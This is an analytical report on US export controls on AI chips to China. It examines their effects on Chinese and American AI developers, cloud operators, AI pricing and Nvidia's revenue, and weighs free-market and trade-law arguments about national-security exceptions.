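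The controls may therefore reduce competition within China. If only the largest companies can get enough chips, start-ups may have to sell themselves, rely on state funding or give up training frontier models. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that talented engineers may move to wherever the computing power is. Some could go abroad, but others could join Alibaba or ByteDance. China would then have fewer frontier developers, though the remaining ones would not necessarily be weaker.

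### Whether American developers get the chips China doesn't

The controls may benefit American developers by leaving them more chips. In its December 2025 analysis of H200 sales, IFP argues that when supply is tight, each H200 made for China takes capacity away from Blackwells for the United States and its allies. TSMC makes the processors for both chips on the same type of production line, and both need advanced packaging and the same generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

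An H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 has eight, so four H200s use as many stacks as three B200s. The four H200s can do about 7,900 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the three B200s can do about 13,500 trillion. If memory is the only thing in short supply, selling H200s to China means American buyers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as Chinese buyers gain.

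The Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 900,000 chips to China. If they were all H200s, they would use as much memory as 675,000 B200s, or about 11% of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Ending such sales wouldn't necessarily make chips cheaper for American developers, because Nvidia could keep its prices the same and deliver orders sooner.

IFP estimated how sales would change the balance of AI compute produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 exports, its advantage would fall to between 4 and 1.3 times, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times if American developers could make full use of the Blackwells' faster 4-bit arithmetic. These results depend on several assumptions:

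- Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as IFP had earlier assumed they would spend on a reduced version of the Blackwell, and would get 70% as much computing power for the money.
- Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- China would also smuggle in some Blackwells.
- Where supply was tight, manufacturers would shift capacity from Blackwells to H200s.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of legal sales, because IFP counted smuggled chips in the scenarios with exports but not in the one without. IFP also assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy, but Beijing kept most of the H200s out. The loss to American buyers in 2026 was therefore probably much smaller than in IFP's scenarios, except to the extent that Nvidia made chips for Chinese orders it couldn't deliver.

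The trade-off can also fail for other reasons. Banning the sale of finished chips, such as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, doesn't free any factory capacity, although Nvidia's customers could resell them. Graphics cards don't use HBM or advanced packaging, so the millions that Chinese companies have ordered compete with Blackwells only for factory capacity and some other parts. Extra chips also won't help American developers who lack the electricity or data centres to run them.

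Over several years, Chinese orders would give suppliers a reason to build more factories, and American buyers might then benefit from a larger industry. A ban is therefore most likely to help American developers while demand is growing faster than suppliers can expand, as it is now.

### American tenants for Southeast Asian data centres

Rented chips can be switched to new customers much faster, because they are already installed. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The operators expect licences for Chinese customers to be hard to get. James Chai, a researcher at a Singaporean institute, told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies have enough demand to replace the Chinese ones. People in the industry said that operators may have to cut their prices to attract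 American customers.

Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. Last year it sought investors by promising to give Chinese customers access to advanced chips, and ByteDance is its major Chinese customer. Mint reports that Aolani signed up a San Francisco AI company in September and wants at least 70% of its customers to be American by the middle of 2027. Some operators' Chinese contracts let them end the service if American rules changed.

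Other companies are cutting back. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal four days earlier.

American developers are unlikely to get a large supply of cheap computing. ChinaTalk estimates the rented pool at about 1.2 million H100e, which is only 6% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. BIS may also license some of the existing arrangements or exempt them as recommender systems. But a few large, ready-to-use clusters could be very valuable to a single developer, especially when opposition and planning problems slow construction at home.

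### Cheap models and American prices

Chinese open-weight models compete with American developers' models even in the United States. Many American companies now use software that sends simple tasks to a cheap model and harder ones to Claude or ChatGPT. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that this can cut the cost of some work by as much as 95%, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to its own models and the Chinese model GLM.

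American developers responded in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of its mid-range Terra model by 20%, while Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 (Liu, 2026, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). A price index for leading American models fell by almost 25% in the month to mid-August. An executive at the web-hosting company Hostinger said American companies had maintained the prices of their best models and cut those of their mid-range ones (최, *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'*).

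Competition from China probably caused only part of the fall. AI prices were already dropping quickly, and American developers also compete with one another. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

DeepSeek was raising its prices while OpenAI was cutting them:

| Model | Developer | Earlier price per million output tokens | Price in mid-August 2026 |
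|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | new model | $25 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | $3.96 (off-peak $1.98) |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.28 | $1.32 (off-peak $0.66) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6.00 | $1.20 |

During busy hours, DeepSeek's cheaper model now costs slightly more than OpenAI's. OpenAI believes it has an advantage in a price war because it arranged much of its computing power before the cost rose. DeepSeek can't easily cut prices in response if it lacks the chips to serve the extra customers that lower prices would attract.

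The controls protect American developers from services that Chinese companies run, but much less from Chinese models. A hosting company in California can run Chinese models such as V4 or K3 on Nvidia chips regardless of what BIS decides about exports to Malaysia. The controls can weaken competition from these models only by delaying the next generation. Even then, American customers could use cheap open models from Nvidia or the smaller models that Microsoft has introduced.

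### Customers in other countries, and retaliation

American developers could also lose foreign customers if the controls push Chinese companies to give their models away. The Wire China reports that American models' share of Hugging Face downloads fell from 60% to 16% in the four years to November 2025. A researcher in Jakarta told the magazine that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one".

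A download brings in no money, however, and a company that tries Qwen for free might never have paid for Claude. One of Huawei's cloud partners in Indonesia has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have shown interest in AI models. An Indonesian researcher who works with students at ten universities found that they mainly used ChatGPT. If free models lead companies to build their products around Chinese tools, American developers could lose more sales later, but the evidence from Indonesia doesn't yet show that happening.

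The chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese companies to turn foreign users into paying customers. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 data-centre zones in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but not all of the Chinese zones can run AI. Fedasiuk argues that withholding advanced hardware from Chinese developers and cloud companies makes them less able to serve people around the world directly.

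Beijing could retaliate, but not easily against the AI developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so Beijing can't shut them out of the market there. It could still restrict the materials that their hardware suppliers need, as it did with rare earth magnets in 2025. A longer dispute over such materials could deprive American developers of some of the chips that the controls had freed up for them.

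### Which American developers want tighter controls

Anthropic has supported tighter controls more openly than any other large American developer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives three main reasons. Repressive governments currently rely on many people to carry out repression, and AI could take over that work. China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of drones. And if American and Chinese developers have equally capable models, each may feel pressure to release new ones before testing them properly.

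Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's estimate of 13 months without distillation is near the bottom of that range. Some of Anthropic's other expectations have proved wrong. It wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open release, but Moonshot and Alibaba both openly released their largest models that summer.

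Anthropic would also gain commercially, because its Chinese rivals would have fewer chips, more hardware might be available to it, and customers would have less reason to switch to cheaper models. It warns that China could spread subsidised, low-cost AI around the world, and cheap Chinese models put pressure on its own prices in August. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for possible share sales, so the prices they can charge also matter to future investors.

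Critics have accused Anthropic of acting out of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit a company more than the public. He was talking mainly about AI safety laws. Earlier that year Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and so has a commercial interest in the argument, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this account of his views a lie.

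Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position. It stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That loss is small compared with its present sales. Anthropic may well believe its security arguments and also profit from them. Its commercial interest doesn't make its claims about compute and distillation false, but it is a good reason to check them against other sources.

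OpenAI has been less consistent. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that China stay cut off from advanced chips while friendly countries got easier access to American AI. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he doubted that export controls would work, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them.

Google and Microsoft sell cloud services abroad, so their interests depend on which countries the rules cover. Both objected in early 2025 to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Microsoft argued that the rule would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Google said it put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. But in November 2025 Microsoft backed a bill to give American buyers the chance to buy advanced chips before any went to China. The Wall Street Journal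 reported that Google and Meta had taken no public position on the bill.

The companies would also gain different things from a ban on Nvidia's sales to China. IFP notes that OpenAI and Meta rely on Nvidia's chips, while Google uses its own and Anthropic uses both Amazon's and Google's. OpenAI and Meta would therefore gain most directly if Nvidia had fewer Chinese customers. Google and Amazon would benefit if the ban left more memory and packaging capacity for their own chips.

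## What the controls cost American chipmakers

American chipmakers have lost sales because of the controls, and Nvidia has probably borne most of the loss. AMD, its closest American rival, had only about 4% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that these losses also hurt the United States.

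### Huang's argument

Huang made his case in April 2026, in Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*. He described China as the world's second-largest computing market and home to half of all AI developers. He argued that while those developers build on Nvidia's chips, the open models they publish run best on American hardware, but that if Nvidia has to leave, they will build on Huawei's chips instead. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia that adopt Chinese open models would then, he said, have a reason to buy Chinese chips too.

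Patel replied that compute helps American developers reach dangerous capabilities first, and that this gives everyone else time to prepare. Huang asked why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market so that another could benefit. He has a point, since the controls may well leave more chips for American AI developers at the chipmakers' expense.

Huang told Patel that the United States should always have the best chips, and the most of them. In written remarks to lawmakers on 1 December 2026, he accepted that national security requires some limits on sales, and said America is stronger when its companies compete within those limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

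His Senate testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more cautious. He repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but he gave no figure for lost sales and didn't ask for looser controls. He had just got his job back and was facing questions about smuggling, so his caution may reflect the occasion more than his views.

### What Nvidia has lost so far

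Nvidia's annual filings show how much it earns from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue ($ billion) | Revenue from Chinese customers ($ billion) | Chinese share | Research spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 20% | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 25.0 | 19% | 12.9 |
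| 2026 | 215.9 | 19.7 | 9% | 18.5 |

Nvidia's *Segment Information* explains that the chips may go outside the country where the customer has its headquarters. The Chinese figures can therefore include chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre abroad, but they leave out chips that a Singaporean cloud company buys and rents to ByteDance.

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026, but the true loss was probably larger, because its sales to everyone else rose by 86%. If Chinese customers had still provided 20% of revenue, as in fiscal 2024, they would have spent about $50 billion, $30 billion more than they did. Huang has also valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

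The $30 billion is a rough estimate. It assumes Nvidia could have made the extra chips without taking any from other customers, and that Beijing would have allowed their import. On the other hand, the United States had already restricted sales by fiscal 2024, so China's share might have been higher than 20% without any controls.

The most certain loss is Nvidia's on the H20, a chip it had designed for China. When the government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of the chip and had committed to buying parts for more. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. That was about 3% of its operating income for the year. The licences it received in August brought in only about $60 million.

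The H200 has done a little better. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, but the company then stopped shipping the chips. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The lost H200 sales are therefore at least partly due to Chinese policy.

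### Whether Nvidia's share fell to zero

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Fortune, 2025), but IDC estimated Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped there at 55% for 2025 and 34% for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in that half-year, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000 (Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

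A 44% fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. IDC's total for the year is about 2.2 million, which leaves about a million for the second half, a period in which Huang said Nvidia's share was zero.

IDC and Huang may be counting different things. IDC counts chips, so a less powerful card adds as much to Nvidia's share as its best processor, and IDC didn't specify which products it included. Baptista and Pan add that the count may include smuggled chips, which Nvidia wouldn't count as its own sales to China. Huang was probably talking about the data-centre chips that Nvidia sells there legally, and those sales were close to zero in late 2025.

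Nvidia still does a lot of business with Chinese companies, though. The $7.9 billion it earned from them in the three months to July 2026 was more than its quarterly average for any year in the table. If it also delivers all the graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered, at close to their total list price of over $35 billion, it will recover much of the market Huang says it has lost.

The starting figure of 95% is plausible for the years before the controls. UBS estimated that Chinese firms had 10% of the market in the first half of 2023, so Nvidia had at most 90% by then. Its share has clearly fallen a lot, but not to zero.

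### Lost sales while chips are scarce

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Lost orders cost a company little if it can sell the same chips to someone else. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, customers outside China want 120 and Chinese customers want 15. It sells 100 chips whether or not it can sell to China. If demand outside China falls to 80, Nvidia sells 95 chips with access to China and 80 without it.

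The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule on remote access to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10% to 14% of the current annual rate. Kress said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because so many other customers are waiting for chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both views. Kress has the better argument as long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill.

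Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers expand once they are sure of demand. If he is right, Nvidia could have chips to spare before the end of the decade, and each lost Chinese order would then cost it the full profit on the sale.

A fall in demand would be expensive for Nvidia because it has promised to buy so much from suppliers. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of long-term agreements to buy memory. About $203 billion of the total falls due in fiscal 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia could use most memory in chips for any country, so it wouldn't necessarily have to write off these purchases as it did the H20's parts, but it would still need enough buyers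 for those chips.

Nvidia also depends more on American customers than it used to. They provided 69% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, up from 52% two years earlier. The largest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the latest quarter. If they cut their spending by a fifth, Nvidia would lose about $48 billion a year, roughly what Huang says the Chinese market is worth. Chinese orders could offset some of that loss if Chinese companies were still spending and Beijing let them buy.

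### Whether lost revenue means less research

Opponents of the controls often argue that lost sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls* summarises a version of this argument from ITIF, a Washington think tank, and reports that American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024.

Nvidia spends a much smaller share of its revenue on research. Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, its revenue grew by $155 billion and its research spending by $9.8 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about six cents of extra research spending. At that rate, another $30 billion from China would have added about $1.9 billion, or 10%, to the research budget.

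Even that may be too high, because Nvidia doesn't seem short of money for research. In the latest quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about one and a half times what it spent on research in all of fiscal 2026. When Patel asked why Nvidia didn't develop several completely different chip designs at once, Huang said it could afford to but had no better idea than its current one. Lost Chinese revenue has probably reduced payments to shareholders more than research spending. A less profitable company might have to choose between the two.

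CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading semiconductor companies in the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the recent controls had harmed innovation.

This study covers the right industry and controls, but it can't rule out harm to American chipmakers. Research spending can rise after a new rule and still be lower than it would have been without it, especially during a boom. Patents also take years to reflect a change in research budgets.

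### What happened to other American suppliers

Smaller and less sought-after companies may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers that the government had barred from exporting certain technologies to selected Chinese firms. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Crosignani and colleagues put the resulting fall in the suppliers' market value at $130 billion.

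*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports lower profits and employment at the affected companies. Suppliers became more likely to end relations even with Chinese customers that the controls didn't target, so the cost can extend beyond the sales the rules forbid. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping chips it had permission to sell may be a recent example.

These results mostly concern older controls on particular Chinese companies, so they don't measure what the AI chip rules have cost Nvidia. The company lost Chinese sales while customers were waiting for chips, which is unusual. The paper is a better guide to what a chipmaker might face once supply catches up with demand. The $130 billion is a fall in stock market value rather than lost sales, and it depends partly on investors' fears about future restrictions.

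Marco Macchiavelli, one of the paper's authors, has also argued publicly that export controls hurt American companies. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies that controls do reduce profits, but that American firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is a foreign company supplying what an American one can't, because China still gets the technology and the American company loses the customer.

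CEPA, another think tank, argues that this happened before, when tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The comparison fits AI chips less well for now, because Chinese buyers can't get enough good substitutes from Huawei and the United States also restricts many chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

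Economic models give larger and more alarming numbers, but for much broader restrictions:

- **Controls on emerging technologies.** ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019) estimated that American firms could lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years, and that 18,000 to 74,000 jobs would be at risk. ITIF made this forecast three years before the AI chip controls, when officials were considering restrictions on a wide range of technologies.
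- **A complete break with China.** ITIF's later model covers American chip companies losing the whole Chinese market. It predicts over 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry and nearly 500,000 fewer elsewhere. The second number seems to follow from the first, because ITIF assumes that each chip job supports 5.7 others.

Neither model separates AI chips from other chips, and the second includes the ordinary chips that American companies still sell to China. Nvidia's growth since 2022 also shows that a forecast can be far off if it leaves out a boom in demand outside China.

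Newer research uses better data but still hasn't isolated the cost of the AI chip rules. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper published by the US Census Bureau, uses records of individual export transactions. It finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also treats the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia as a natural experiment, and finds that they made American firms less likely to export the targeted goods there. Russia was never as large a market for advanced chips as China, so the result is weak evidence about Nvidia. Controls on AI chips are hard to study this way because they affect a few very unusual companies, and economists have no similar unaffected companies to compare them with.

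### Whether Nvidia's software keeps customers

Huang's long-term argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, being hard for developers to switch away from. Most AI developers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch instead of programming the chip directly. The framework calls small programs, known as kernels, to do each kind of calculation. Nvidia provides fast kernels for multiplying large tables of numbers, along with software that moves data between chips.

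A developer who switches to Huawei needs equivalents for all of these. Engineers have to replace any custom kernels, tune the new ones to the chip's memory and get thousands of chips to exchange data reliably. They must also check that the new system produces the same results, because small numerical differences can build up and ruin a training run. A new model design may mean repeating some of this work.

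Nvidia's size also makes switching less attractive. Huang told Patel that several hundred million of its GPUs are in use and that every cloud company has them, so code written for CUDA will run almost anywhere. Developers also trust CUDA because it is mature. When a program fails, the fault is probably in their own code, whereas on a new system they may spend days finding out that the system is at fault.

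The largest developers can do the work of switching chips. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that OpenAI writes many of its own kernels. He also noted that sales of Teslas and iPhones in China hadn't stopped Chinese companies from building successful rivals. Huang answered that drivers can easily change car brands, but moving software to a new kind of chip takes a huge amount of work that most people would rather avoid. He is probably right about small companies and universities. CUDA gives leading AI developers a reason to stay with Nvidia, but they could still leave if its chips became too expensive.

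DeepSeek's experience supports both of them. Its failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips shows how hard it is to leave CUDA, but it has since decided to switch. It had little choice, so its decision doesn't show that Chinese developers would have left CUDA if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. But once a developer has done the work of moving to Huawei, it can keep using both systems, so Nvidia might not win back all of its business if sales resumed.

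Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. He fears that such a model would run worse on American hardware and so encourage other countries to buy from Huawei. The worry is more than a lobbying point, because Nvidia also warns investors of a similar risk in its annual filing, that open models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' platforms.

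But this would happen only if the model ran so much better on Huawei's chips that customers accepted slower hardware, and if Huawei had enough chips to export. Nvidia and its customers can also adapt an open-weight model themselves. Patel said he trusted Nvidia's engineers to do it. Huang objected that AI involves more than optimising kernels, but then said they would do their best.

Some people hope that China's dependence on Nvidia would give Washington power over China. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this approach to a drug dealer's, saying Nvidia wants to "hook" China and then have power over it. Dario Amodei thinks it can't work, because China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. The Korea Times quotes both. Washington can only use this power by threatening to cut off supplies, and every threat, such as the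 sudden licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025, gives Chinese companies another reason to leave Nvidia.

Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA also requires selling them enough chips to build on. A few thousand H200s for university laboratories wouldn't stop Alibaba from investing in its own chips. Sales large enough to keep Alibaba on CUDA would add a lot to the Chinese compute that the controls are meant to limit. The graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered may partly solve this problem. The cards run CUDA and need no licence, so developers who use them for inference will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, even though the cards are far weaker than the restricted chips.

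## Whether free-market principles rule the controls out

Free-market critics of the chip controls object to Nvidia's lost sales, but also to the government's justification for the rules. They think officials should have to show a serious harm before they stop a company from selling a commercial product, and that the chip rules go beyond any harm officials have shown. But few of these critics oppose every export control. Moore (2026), in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside*, calls the controls "like a tariff we impose on our products" but accepts that some export controls make sense for national security.

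### The argument and its premises

The free-market argument against the controls has four premises:

- A voluntary sale benefits both the buyer and the seller.
- Any harm to other people is small, or the government can deal with it more directly than by stopping the sale.
- Officials don't know enough to decide which chips are dangerous.
- Licensing encourages companies to lobby for rules that suit them.

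If all four are true, the controls leave people worse off overall.

A chip sale benefits both the buyer and the seller. Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $9,000 and sells it for $30,000 to a company in Hangzhou that would have paid up to $50,000. Nvidia gains $21,000 and the buyer gains $20,000, and a ban eliminates both gains. Applying this reasoning to the whole market, Moore estimates that American chipmakers lose $50 billion of sales a year, which at a 70% margin means $35 billion of profit and about $7.5 billion of tax revenue. His total assumes that nobody else would buy the chips, which isn't true while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill.

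When the first rules came out in 2022, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought they were too broad and argued for dealing with the harm more directly: "A scalpel is almost always better than a hatchet." The United States had previously tried to ban military sales to China while permitting commercial ones. Cato accepted that a broader rule might be necessary, because China encourages its armed forces to use commercial technology.

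A ban on military buyers alone works only if sellers can tell who will use the chips. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military were among the buyers of Super Micro's servers, although both were already on the Entity List. If a ban on the whole country didn't keep chips from these universities, a narrower ban would probably do worse, because other Chinese companies could buy chips legally and pass them on.

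There is good evidence that officials struggle to choose the right threshold. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of Cato as saying that a lot of training doesn't in itself make an AI model "intelligent or risky". He was criticising the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for models, but BIS has had similar trouble with chips. Nvidia designed first the H800 and then the H20 to fall just under BIS's limits.

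Market prices don't contain the missing information either. The price of an H200 depends on what it costs to make and what customers will pay, so it doesn't show how much the chip would help the Chinese military. In The Daily Economy's *The National-Security Exception to Free Trade Is Real. So Are Its Tradeoffs*, a committed free trader sets out the arguments for and against H200 sales and admits to having "no idea" which is correct.

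If nobody knows, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Free-market writers usually put it on the government. Supporters of the controls can reply that a mistaken sale is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. BIS can refuse a sale this year and license it next year, although the customer may have switched to Huawei by then. It can't get back chips that are already in China.

The evidence on lobbying is also strong. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open markets, blames "special interest lobbying" for Congress wanting to go further than the Trump administration. Its example is Micron, the American memory maker, which Reuters identified as a driving force behind the Match Act. Micron would benefit if its Chinese competitor CXMT couldn't buy good equipment. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* criticises the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American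 buyers priority for advanced chips, partly because the bill would let "private petitioners" try to block exports.

Companies also lobby to loosen controls. CNAS (2025) attributes the return of H20 sales to lobbying by Jensen Huang. Lobbying is therefore a reason to distrust licensing decisions, whether they restrict sales or permit them. It is a weaker argument against a fixed limit that applies to every seller, because companies have less to gain from lobbying officials once the limit is set.

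### Adam Smith's exception for defence

The best-known reply comes from Adam Smith, whose *Wealth of Nations* (1776) is the classic case for free trade. In Book IV, chapter 2, he defended the Navigation Acts, English laws that reserved much of the country's shipping trade for its own ships and sailors. Smith thought these laws made the country poorer because fewer foreign ships came to buy and sell. He supported them anyway because Britain's defence depended on its sailors and ships, and defence "is of much more importance than opulence".

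Smith also approved of the laws' effect on Holland, which he considered the only naval power able to endanger England at the time. The two countries were not at war when England passed the law he was discussing, but they were bitterly hostile. His example resembles the chip controls because he accepted a loss of trade partly to weaken a military rival.

Smith was much less tolerant of restrictions that served manufacturers. In chapter 8 of the same book, he criticised British laws against exporting certain machines and against skilled workers moving abroad, and mocked their aim of helping British industry by holding back its neighbours. Chip controls resemble the Navigation Acts if their purpose is to limit China's military power, and the machinery laws if it is to protect American AI companies from competition. Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead could serve either purpose.

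According to The Daily Economy, Caleb Petitt disputes the usual reading of Smith, arguing that Smith didn't think national security justified a retreat from free trade. But the national security exception doesn't depend on Smith's authority, and present-day critics of the controls accept it too. Packard (2022), in *Why We Should Be Wary of Export Controls*, supported the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, accepts controls on items of critical military, intelligence or national security importance.

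### What trade law allows, and how far the exception stretches

International trade law contains a similar exception. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments signed in 1947, generally forbids bans and quotas on exports as well as imports. Article XXI permits action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

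- The action concerns nuclear materials.
- It concerns trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The government takes it during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

The United States says each government can judge for itself whether the exception applies. But since 2019, panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the agreement, have ruled that they may check whether an emergency exists. According to Kim (2025), the panels limit the exception to war or a complete break in relations. Kim concludes that the subsidies in the CHIPS Act would not qualify. The paper also discusses China's WTO complaint against the chip controls.

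On that reading, the controls could hardly count as a response to an emergency, because the United States and China still trade on a huge scale. The clause on military supplies fits better, but mainly for chips that reach the armed forces. It is harder to apply to chips for civilian uses such as recommending videos. A ruling might have little practical effect, because a government that lost could leave the case unresolved by appealing. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

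Governments can easily stretch a security exception. *Export Controls* (Bown, 2020) describes how the first Trump administration used national security to justify tariffs on nearly $50 billion of steel and aluminium, most of it from allies such as Canada. Bown warns, "If everything is about national security, nothing is about national security." *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) finds that governments have announced ten times as many security-related trade policies a year since 2019. It also finds that the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses doubled in length over two decades, and that recent additions have had less military use.

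Chip policy has already extended beyond China. ITIF (2025) objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to 120 countries, including Israel and India. The argument for denying chips to a military rival doesn't by itself justify limiting sales to a friendly country, unless that country is likely to pass them on to the rival.

Packard proposed several safeguards six months before the first chip controls. He wanted a narrow definition of national security, cooperation with allies, quick appeals to the courts and a yearly review. He also wanted controls to expire unless the government showed they were still necessary. The Semiconductor Industry Association adds that the government should use precise, objective criteria and shouldn't usually restrict goods that foreign companies also sell.

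The chip controls meet some of these conditions. TPP is a precise measure, although case-by-case review is imprecise. Few foreign suppliers could replace American ones now. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites figures showing that Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips supplied 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But BIS has not given the limits an expiry date, so nobody has to show periodically that an old threshold still serves its purpose.

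### The cost the seller doesn't bear

The economic reason for a defence exception is that a sale can harm people who take no part in it, a harm economists call an externality. In the earlier example, Nvidia made $21,000 on a chip. If that chip strengthened China's military enough that the United States had to spend another $25,000 on defence, Americans would lose $4,000 overall. Nvidia would still want to make the sale, because taxpayers would bear the defence cost.

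Bown describes how, in the 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded their governments' controls to sell the Soviet Union technology for quieter submarine propellers, which made its submarines harder to detect. Members of Congress were furious that the United States might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars more on defence as a result, none of which the two companies would have paid. Bown argues that when a sale creates a real threat of this kind, an export control can be the best available policy, because it deals with the problem at its source.

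Alekseev and Lin calculate how large a tax on exports would correct the harm. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax is:

Tax as a share of the buyer's price = (1 + r × s) / e

Here r is the exporting country's military spending divided by its rival's, s is the share of sales that goes to the rival's military, and e is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. If r is 3, s is 20% and e is 4, the best tax is 40% of the price. With no military sales it would be 25%, so security accounts for 15 percentage points. If the buyer could switch suppliers more easily, so that e were 8, security would account for only 7.5 points.

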